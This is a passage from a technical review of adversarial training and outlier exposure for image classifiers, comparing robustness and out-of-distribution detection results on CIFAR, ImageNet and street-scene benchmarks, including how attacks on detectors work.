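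TRADES itself has no clear advantage over standard adversarial training. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, cite earlier work showing that the two perform about equally well after careful tuning. Hou and Liu trained both, along with two other methods, on a ResNet-18 and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
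|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| TRADES, weight 2 | 81.9% | 41.5% |
| MART, weight 5 | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| NuAT | 80.2% | 46.2% |

TRADES is slightly worse on both measures here, though a weight of 6 would probably have made it more robust. MART puts more weight on misclassified pictures, and NuAT uses a different penalty. Both gain a few points under attack and lose a similar amount on clean pictures. These results use PGD alone, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so differences this small may disappear under AutoAttack.

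### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a large network can usually train long after fitting its training pictures without doing much worse on new ones. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising while robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls substantially. This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it occurs even when the training attack is strong.

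A plausible explanation is that the network has to fit a whole ball around each picture. With only 50,000 training pictures, it can fit those balls without learning a rule that works in the balls around new pictures.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images is near its peak. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains from nearly all recent changes to the algorithm, including TRADES. RobustBench lists their network, trained with the standard objective, at 53.4% robust accuracy, close to the 53.1% for TRADES, although their network is wider. The original adversarial training entry is listed at 44.0%. Much of the apparent gain from changing the objective may therefore have come from when training stopped.

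Ordinary augmentation is a less reliable remedy. Addepalli and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which strongly changes colour, contrast and shape, lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 48.1% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.6% to 54.0% on a larger network, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They argue that because the attack works on individual pixels, perturbations of a heavily recoloured picture differ from those the network will face at test time. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, leaves most low-level detail intact. They report that it raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points on WideResNet-70-16. On a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

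Their own method changes both the training data and the objective. It uses mild and strong augmentations, with separate normalisation layers for each kind to rescale the network's features, and it penalises differences between the predictions for different versions of the same picture. With the same architecture as the 56.2% AWP entry, it reached 57.8% robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy from 85.4% to 88.7%.

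Outliers can also reduce overfitting. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, added OOD images to adversarial training and gave them uniform targets, much as outlier exposure does. Suppose a network has learned to treat a certain background texture as weak evidence for "horse". Training on outliers with the same texture and a uniform target discourages the network from using that texture, so an attacker has one less feature to exploit. Robust accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, even though the added images had little visible connection with the known classes.

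### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of synthetic pictures and their quality. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on pictures from seven generator settings. One of their fitted formulas for the TRADES loss is

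$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces $E'$. Better pictures lower $B'$ and $E'$. The fit puts $E'$ at 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical synthetic pictures that match the real ones perfectly, so some loss remains even then.

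With good pictures, the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase network size and data at about the same rate. With pictures from the poorest generator, it is better to put more of the computation into a larger network, because adding poor pictures helps little. The loss also stops improving sooner on lower-quality data. By these estimates, the previous record holder was too large and had been trained on too few pictures. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures, reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The 73.7% record then came from a much larger run with 300 million synthetic pictures.

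One network trained only on synthetic pictures reached 71.7%. This is a little surprising, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10. Presumably the benefit comes from the many variations on the original pictures, which are harder to memorise.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. To see why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of the research team the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The three members' answers imply an average human accuracy of 90.5% on the full set, assuming people would get all the other attacked pictures right. The team judged 727 of the misclassified pictures invalid because they either no longer showed any clear object or clearly showed an object of the wrong class. Leaving these out raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

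So a perturbation of 8/255 is not always invisible on CIFAR-10, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues had argued. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to a person, but to fool a robust network, the attacker more often has to change what the picture seems to show. The figure for humans is rough, because there were only three participants and nobody optimised the perturbations to fool them. It still suggests that part of the remaining gap is a fault in the test, which keeps the label "horse" on a picture that the attack has made look like a dog. But most of the network's errors are on pictures people can still recognise.

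### Stronger attacks and other kinds of change

An attacker may exceed the budget used in training, and robustness weakens gradually beyond that budget. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 had 65.5% accuracy against attacks at 4/255 and 36.6% at 8/255. Against attacks at 8/255, a network trained at that budget had 43.1% accuracy and a normally trained network had 0%. Training at half the attacker's budget therefore gave most of the protection of training at the full budget.

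An attack's budget can also use a different norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value, which forces the attacker to spread the change thinly. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and an $\ell_1$ budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common test budgets are 2 for $\ell_2$, which allows an attacker to switch four colour values from fully dark to fully bright, and 75 for $\ell_1$, which allows 75 such switches. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ cap of 4/255 never includes changes that concentrated.

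Training against attacks in one norm still gives some protection against attacks in other norms, and this protection increases with scale. Wang, Li and colleagues trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and their largest network beat the previous best $\ell_\infty$-trained networks by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attack and 13 under $\ell_1$. Singh, Croce and Hein found that $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet networks resisted $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks better when they began with a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the picture straight into patches.

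Natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, are a form of covariate shift with no attacker behind it. On a version of CIFAR-10 with many such corruptions, RobustBench gives these accuracies:

| Training | Network | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.5% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$, extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 82.8% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$, extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.2% |
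| AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | 88.8% |

Adversarial training looks useful here, but the adversarially trained networks are larger than the ordinary one and had extra data. AugMix, which blends several randomly augmented versions of each picture, did slightly better with a much smaller network and no adversarial examples in training. Combining the two methods can help. On another small network, AugMix alone reached 86.6%, and adding a form of adversarial training that measures perceptual distance raised this to 88.5%.

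Some serious failures also don't show up in the average. At the highest severity of fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. The usual explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine pixel patterns (high spatial frequencies) and rely on broad ones (low frequencies). That helps with noise, which mostly disturbs fine detail, but hurts with fog, which changes brightness and contrast over large areas.

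On ImageNet, even the average benefit is doubtful. An adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 has 36.1% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Corruption lowers its accuracy by somewhat fewer points, but its accuracy on clean images is 68.6% instead of 76.7%. Augmentation is therefore the more dependable choice for known classes in bad conditions, unless an attacker is also a concern.

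### Unfamiliar classes

A picture of an airplane lies far outside the ball around any picture of a cat or dog, so the adversarial training objective doesn't cover it. Training on those balls could still improve OOD detection, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether it does. The study compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training against PGD. None had been trained for OOD detection. The study applied 21 detectors that work on a finished network and measured AUROC on eight sets of outliers, which ranged from closely related classes to handwritten digits and artificial test images.

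The adversarially trained networks were mostly less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which labels 76.2% of clean pictures correctly, and they also tended to detect outliers less well. Across all 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as more elaborate training pushed accuracy higher (−0.08). The rise is therefore much better supported than the decline. Most of the networks on the rising side are adversarially trained.

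Lower accuracy can reduce AUROC directly, because some detectors mistake misclassified familiar pictures for outliers. With the maximum softmax probability, the average AUROC was 90.7% for familiar pictures the network had classified correctly and 67.7% for those it had misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. It would fall from 85.2% at 76.2% accuracy to 82.4% at 64.0%, the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench, even if the network had become no worse at separating either group from outliers.

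This cannot be the whole explanation, since Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they counted only correctly labelled pictures. They also point out that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits. A robust network is less confident about familiar pictures, so their confidence scores are closer to those of outliers. The rise fits this explanation, as it was steep for detectors based on confidence and modest for some that measure distances between features. A distance-based detector is therefore probably the better one to try first with an adversarially trained network.

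The study is correlational, covers one main architecture and averages over many detectors, so it does not show that adversarial training must harm detection. But it also gives no evidence that robustness to small perturbations improves detection.

### Confidence far from the training data

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect much. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, where the logit of each class $k$ is

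$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The class with the steepest slope, $v_k \cdot x$, pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. They prove that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in any region.

Suppose the "dog" logit grows by 0.1 more than the "cat" logit for each unit of $\alpha$, and the constants are equal. The probability of "dog" is 0.52 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 50$. Adversarial training might make the slopes less steep. If it halved the difference between them, the probability would reach 0.993 at $\alpha = 100$ instead, but it would still approach 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

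Real pictures cannot go to infinity, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. But even within those limits, adversarial training covers almost none of the input space. A ball of radius 8/255 spans at most 16/255 of the range of each pixel value. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is less than $10^{-3600}$ of the space, and 300 million balls would hardly change the exponent. Most of that space is noise, and a network can give sensible outputs in places where it has not trained, but the objective doesn't require it to.

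Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied how networks classify images in the rest of the input space. They started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient ascent until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times for each class, on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, so images that it confidently classifies as "cat" can differ in almost every possible way. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions by the same measure.

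Adversarial training has some effect far from the training data. It greatly narrows the set of images that a network classifies with confidence, and moves that set away from random noise. When a search altered a noise image until the network reached 90% confidence, a tiny change was enough for an ordinary network. For the most robust networks, the search had to move about as far as the distance between two unrelated noise images. For a few classes, including "horse" and "deer", the search on a robust network produced recognisable animals.

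Most of the images it found still looked like noise to a person, including on a network with 71% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give correctly classified test photographs only 60% to 70% confidence. A detector based on softmax confidence would rank those noise images as more familiar than a typical photograph of a cat or dog.

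## Which inputs does outlier exposure help with?

Outlier exposure works best on unfamiliar classes that have something in common with the auxiliary outliers. New classes that closely resemble the known ones are harder to detect, and accuracy on known classes can fall when their appearance changes. Plain outlier exposure gives almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

### The original experiments

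In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on classifiers for five image collections: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For the first three, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Those pictures were too small for the other two classifiers, so their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, after the standard 1,000 classes were removed.

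The researchers then tested each detector on eight or nine collections of outliers it had not trained on, with five familiar pictures for every outlier. To avoid tuning the method to the test, they chose the weight $\lambda$ using other outliers, such as familiar pictures cut into patches and shuffled. The table gives averages over the test collections. "Flagged" is the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

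| Familiar data | Flagged, before | Flagged, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The gains varied a lot between test collections. These are some of the individual false positive rates behind the averages:

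| Familiar data | Test outliers | Flagged, before | Flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |

The middle three rows are near-OOD tests, and they show little or no improvement. The last row is also a near-OOD test, but its improvement is very large. A likely reason is that the auxiliary outliers used in training came from the same wider ImageNet collection as the test outliers. The scene classifier trained on the same kind of outliers, but these were mostly pictures of objects, which helped it little in recognising a new kind of scene.

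Some of the remaining error came from the detection score, which uses only the highest class probability. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the same networks but scored each input by how far the whole predicted distribution was from uniform, the false positive rate fell from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

Outlier exposure also brought confidence closer to accuracy. In a test where half the pictures were outliers, and so impossible to label correctly, the typical gap between a CIFAR-10 network's confidence and its accuracy was 19.4 percentage points without outlier exposure and 9.3 with it. Both networks had already received the standard correction for overconfidence, which rescales the logits.

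### What made the outliers useful

The diversity of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from varying numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most outliers with few false alarms. A random ranking would score about 17%, because one test picture in six was an outlier. The detector scored 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. More classes hardly helped after that. When the datasets were swapped, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers barely improved on the baseline.

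The number of outlier images was less important. The main experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and cutting the set to 50,000 images made almost no difference. Realism helped. In-distribution images with added noise failed as outliers, and real photographs worked better than GAN images.

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. When the house-number classifier was trained with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers, its false positive rate on emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. It can matter more that the training outliers are close to the familiar data, because if they differ in some superficial way, the network can reduce its loss without learning anything about the classes.

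Two later studies give a rough idea of how much depends on the auxiliary set. Both fine-tuned the same type of network on CIFAR-10, and their networks were almost equally good before outlier exposure. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, and Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet. The figures are the shares of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures:

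| Test outliers | No outliers in training | 80 Million Tiny Images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59–60% | 5.4% | 21.8% |
| Places365 scenes | 60–61% | 12.0% | 44.9% |
| iSUN scenes | 56–57% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Other training details may differ, but the gaps on textures and Places365 are large. In the last column, the detector catches every iSUN scene but misses almost half of the Places365 scenes, which is odd if it is responding to what the pictures show. It may have learned to recognise traces left by shrinking the images, which Tiny ImageNet and iSUN could share. An average over several test collections can therefore look good because the detector recognises these traces rather than the content of the images.

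### Near and far outliers in current benchmarks

Detectors that need no outliers have improved a great deal since 2018. One of the best in the 2026 comparison by Shen and colleagues is Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes after scaling all features to the same length. The figures are again the shares of outliers missed:

| Method | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
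|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | No | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| Feature subspaces | Yes | 4.4% | 36.3% |

Plain outlier exposure still beats Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 but is clearly worse on ImageNet. The ImageNet detectors that didn't use outliers ran on a network with 68.7% accuracy, while outlier exposure used one with 75.9%. Detection tends to improve with accuracy, so the less accurate network probably hurt Mahalanobis++'s results.

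Learning separate feature subspaces for familiar inputs and outliers gave the best average on both. Its advantage over Mahalanobis++ depends strongly on the kind of outlier, however. Shen and colleagues report that it missed fewer near outliers on ImageNet (41.2% against 71.2%) and slightly more far ones (31.5% against 27.9%). The results for the individual collections are more informative:

| Method | Species (far) | Textures (far) | SUN scenes (near) | Places scenes (near) |
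|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 50.2% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Feature subspaces | 7.9% | 55.1% | 30.7% | 51.7% |

The results on the two far collections are opposite, so their average is a poor guide to far outliers in general. The species photographs are also arguably near outliers under the definitions in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022), because they look much like many ImageNet photographs. The paper defines near OOD as pictures that look like the familiar data but show something else, and far OOD as pictures that differ in both appearance and content. Mukhoti and colleagues also point out that no measure of nearness is independent of the model.

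The subspace method's performance also depends on the outliers used in training. The ImageNet results came from training with a very broad auxiliary set. Shen and colleagues instead used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and 800 others as outliers. The method missed 63.6% of test outliers, compared with 69.2% for ordinary outlier exposure, but its AUROC was lower (80.8% against 85.8%).

Plain outlier exposure does help with near outliers on smaller images. In *Learning to Augment Distributions*, a CIFAR-10 detector trained with outlier exposure missed 29.4% of CIFAR-100 images, while the best detector trained without outliers missed 40.0%. Near outliers are still much harder to detect than ordinary photographs from other sources, of which the outlier exposure detector missed only 4.7% on average.

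### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

An image classifier gives an output for every picture, but an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a scene, can miss an unknown object because it is trained to treat everything outside the listed classes as background. Confidence scores can't help with these missed objects, since the detector only scores the boxes it draws.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*, dealt with this by training detectors to find outliers as an extra class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used 90 kinds. An image generator painted the objects into real street photographs, in place of a known object or on empty road. Another model checked whether the object was there and corrected its bounding box. The main training set had 15,604 synthetic outliers and 82,197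 known objects.

They tested the detectors on real photographs of unexpected objects. For comparison, they took a detector trained only on known objects and counted any box it drew around an unknown object as a success:

| Test set | Found, known objects only | Found, with synthetic outliers | False alarms, known objects only | False alarms, with synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 85.2% | 144 | 471 |
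| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 64.6% | 3,932 | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 57.3% | 6,772 | 1,222 |

On RoadAnomaly, outlier exposure reduced false alarms but did not increase detections. RoadAnomaly's photographs come from the web, and some show a flock of sheep, whereas each training picture came from a vehicle camera and contained at most three outliers. The benefit here seems to depend on the setting as well as the object.

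The detectors benefited mostly from the variety of objects ChatGPT listed, and did not need to have seen the particular objects in the tests. Twenty of the 90 kinds it listed appeared in the test sets. With one detector, removing those 20 lowered average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms, by 1.5 points or less, while removing 20 kinds that were not in the tests lowered it by up to half a point. With a second detector, removing the overlapping kinds lowered average precision on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, and removing the others lowered it by 4.1.

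The number of synthetic outliers again mattered less than one might expect. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 12.0% with no synthetic outliers, 46.4% with a quarter of them, and 48.7% with all of them. Correct annotations mattered more. The image generator sometimes painted a new car where it was supposed to replace a car with an outlier, and without a check the detector would have trained on the new car as an outlier.

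### The gap between training outliers and real ones

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a mathematical account of why the choice of outliers matters. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the expected loss on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{aux}}$ the expected loss on auxiliary outliers and $R_{\text{real}}$ the expected loss on the outliers that the deployed model will meet. If $\hat\theta$ are the weights that training finds, then under certain assumptions, with high probability,

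$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{real}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta\big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\big] + \alpha L\,W + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the outlier loss, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of familiar inputs and auxiliary outliers. $L$ is the most the outlier loss can change per unit of distance. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary and real outliers, which is the smallest average distance the auxiliary outliers would have to be moved to match the distribution of the real ones.

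Suppose inputs are points on a line, with auxiliary outliers at 4 and 6 and real ones at 9 and 11. Each auxiliary outlier must move 5 units to match a real one, so $W = 5$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $L = 0.1$, this gap adds 0.5 to the bound. Collecting more outliers at 4 and 6 shrinks the last term but not the 0.5. That agrees with the finding that 50,000 varied pictures were about as good as many more from the same source.

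The bound is only an upper limit, so when the distance is large, detection is no longer guaranteed but may still work. For example, the house-number detector did very well on emojis after training on photographs. For a deep network, $L$ can also be so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. The bound is more useful for explaining which problem extra data can't solve.

The same paper tries to reduce the gap by training on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers. This replaces $W$ with $W-\rho$, or with zero if $\rho$ exceeds $W$. With $\rho = 2$ in the example, the gap adds 0.3 instead of 0.5. But the first term of the bound rises because the network has to do well on harder outliers, so a larger $\rho$ is not always better.

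In practice, the method perturbs the network's features for each outlier instead of searching over whole distributions. The share of outliers missed fell from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 pictures as near outliers for CIFAR-10, it fell from 29.4% to 25.5%.

### Is an uncertain label the same as an unfamiliar input?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach of detecting outliers through a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier can be unsure which of its labels is right, and this is a different question from whether the input belongs to the familiar data at all. They show that the two come apart in both directions:

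- **Familiar but uncertain.** Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Classifiers are less certain about these photographs than about others, and their uncertainty separated them from a set of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
- **Unfamiliar but certain.** A small network that had learned to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly the same as on real trucks, so no threshold could separate them.

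The classifiers in these examples never trained on outliers. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not remove the problem, because the network can still predict only the familiar classes. The calculation of its ideal prediction partly supports this, since a blurry familiar picture and a possible outlier can get the same top probability. Li and colleagues also found that the features that best distinguish one collection of outliers often work badly for another.

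One experiment compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure. The outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, the auxiliary set that the OpenOOD benchmark uses. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most of the six collections tested, but not on handwritten digits. It reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. These tests included CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption and photographs from STL-10 and CINIC-10.

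This is a serious problem if the system is supposed to keep working at night or with a different camera. The mechanism is also plausible, because a network trained to be unsure about a wide range of pictures may become less able to use the features it needs to recognize an unusual dog. But the size of the effect may be specific to this setup. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as did the outliers, so the network may have learned to treat the look of ImageNet photographs as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain the drop on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

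Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell in this experiment. But when Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from the start, using a different network and different outliers, the error rate fell from 5.2% to 4.3%. The uniform target therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that training on outliers gives the network information about what lies outside its classes. In the school bus example, it rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes buses from trucks. Li and colleagues themselves say that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That estimate requires some assumption about what the other distribution looks like, which auxiliary outliers provide.

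The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the auxiliary outliers represent those that appear once the system is in use. Suppose training uses equal numbers of familiar pictures and outliers, and one kind of picture makes up 1 in 1,000 of the familiar pictures and 4 in 1,000 of the outliers. An ideal detector gives such a picture a probability of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$ of being an outlier. If the auxiliary set contains no pictures of this kind, the ideal estimate is zero, even if they are common among the outliers that appear in use. If a kind of picture is absent from both sets, the training data don't determine the estimate, which then depends on how the network generalises.

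Li and colleagues accept that an extra outlier class can work if its examples are representative, but they consider this unrealistic in many applications. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the only outliers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. With only two kinds of object, the outlier training set was close to the least diverse possible.

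They also give autonomous driving as an example where each new outlier is different. The street-scene results of Ilyas and colleagues are encouraging, because removing the object types that appeared in the tests from the auxiliary set did little harm with one of the detectors. An auxiliary set may be representative enough without containing the exact objects if it is varied and resembles the deployment setting.

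### Outliers under attack

All of these results are for outliers that nobody has altered. Chen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced ATOM, let an attacker make small changes to each outlier to raise the detector's confidence that it was familiar. The table shows how outlier exposure did, averaged over six collections of test outliers. The share missed is at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures:

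| Familiar data | Test outliers | Share missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 3.66% | 98.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked | 99.94% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unaltered | 49.21% | 88.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked | 100.00% | 0.94% |

The attack almost completely reversed the detector's ranking. Ordinary corruptions, such as blur or noise, were also effective, and using them does not require access to the network's gradients. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each outlier and kept the one that looked most familiar to the detector. The CIFAR-10 detector missed 56.3% of these images.

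The outlier loss depends on the network's output at one point, and the output can change quickly around it. For example, if an outlier's cat, dog and truck logits are all zero, each class has a probability of one third. The outlier loss is then as low as it can be and its gradient is zero, so training on this picture makes no further correction. But the truck logit may still rise steeply when the pixels change in a certain direction.

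Suppose the gradient of the truck logit has an average absolute size of 0.05 per pixel value, while the other two logits stay put. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise the truck logit by about

$$0.05 \times 3072 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

if the gradient stays roughly constant over that distance. The probability of "truck" then goes from 0.33 to about 0.98.

More outliers do not solve this by themselves. They add more points where the prediction should be flat, but two different photographs are usually much further apart than the width of an epsilon-ball, so most of each ball stays unchecked. The difference is visible in the two possible outlier terms:

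$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'+\delta))\Big]$$

Plain outlier exposure minimises the loss at each outlier $x'$, which does not directly limit the network's confidence at a perturbed input $x'+\delta$. The worst-case loss over the ball around $x'$ is low only if the network's confidence stays low throughout the ball.

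## Can the two methods be combined, and do their benefits add up?

Adversarial training and outlier exposure can be combined in one objective, with adversarial training supplying the terms for familiar pictures and outlier exposure those for outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best combination separates familiar pictures from outliers better under attack than either method alone, but does worse than plain outlier exposure on unaltered pictures. With CIFAR-100, most of the advantage under attack disappears.

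### How an attacker targets a detector

A detection attack changes a picture to move the detector's score, whatever happens to the label. Let $O(x)$ be that score, with higher values for more unusual inputs. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, adapt PGD to it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,[\,s\cdot O(x^{t})\,]\big)\Big)$$

The factor $s$ is $+1$ for a familiar picture and $-1$ for an outlier, so the attack makes familiar pictures look more unusual and outliers look more familiar. If the score comes from softmax, the attack flattens the prediction on a dog and sharpens the one on an airplane.

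An attacker who alters both sets at once has a large advantage. Suppose a detector gives a dog a score of 0.2 and an airplane 0.8, and the attacker can move any score by 0.4. Attacking only the dog gives 0.6 against 0.8, and attacking only the airplane gives 0.2 against 0.4, so the dog still correctly scores lower in both cases. Attacking both gives 0.6 for the dog and 0.4 for the airplane, which reverses the order. A detector with an AUROC below 50% under this double attack does worse than guessing, but it may still have some protection against each attack separately.

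To test detection, the attack also has to target the detection score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained network. Its developers had tested detection using an attack on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% under that attack and 54.4% under an attack on the detection score.

### Attacking only the outliers

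The smallest change to outlier exposure is to replace its loss at each outlier with the worst loss in the ball around it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf did this in ACET, a method from the same 2019 paper as their proof about confidence far from the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'+\delta),\,\mathcal{U}\big)\Big]$$

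Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers. Chen and colleagues retrained ACET with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images instead, and attacked the test outliers at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the retrained ACET missed 74.5% of the attacked outliers, while plain outlier exposure missed 99.9%.

Using random crops from ImageNet as the training outliers helped much more. ACET then missed only 17.1% of attacked outliers, while plain outlier exposure still missed 91.3%. Good results here required attacking the outliers during training, but how much this helped depended heavily on which outliers were attacked.

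ATOM combines its outlier mining with attacks on half of the outliers in each batch. Chen and colleagues removed the attacks and the mining in turn. The figures are the shares of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures:

| Training with an extra class | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, no attacks | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100.0% |
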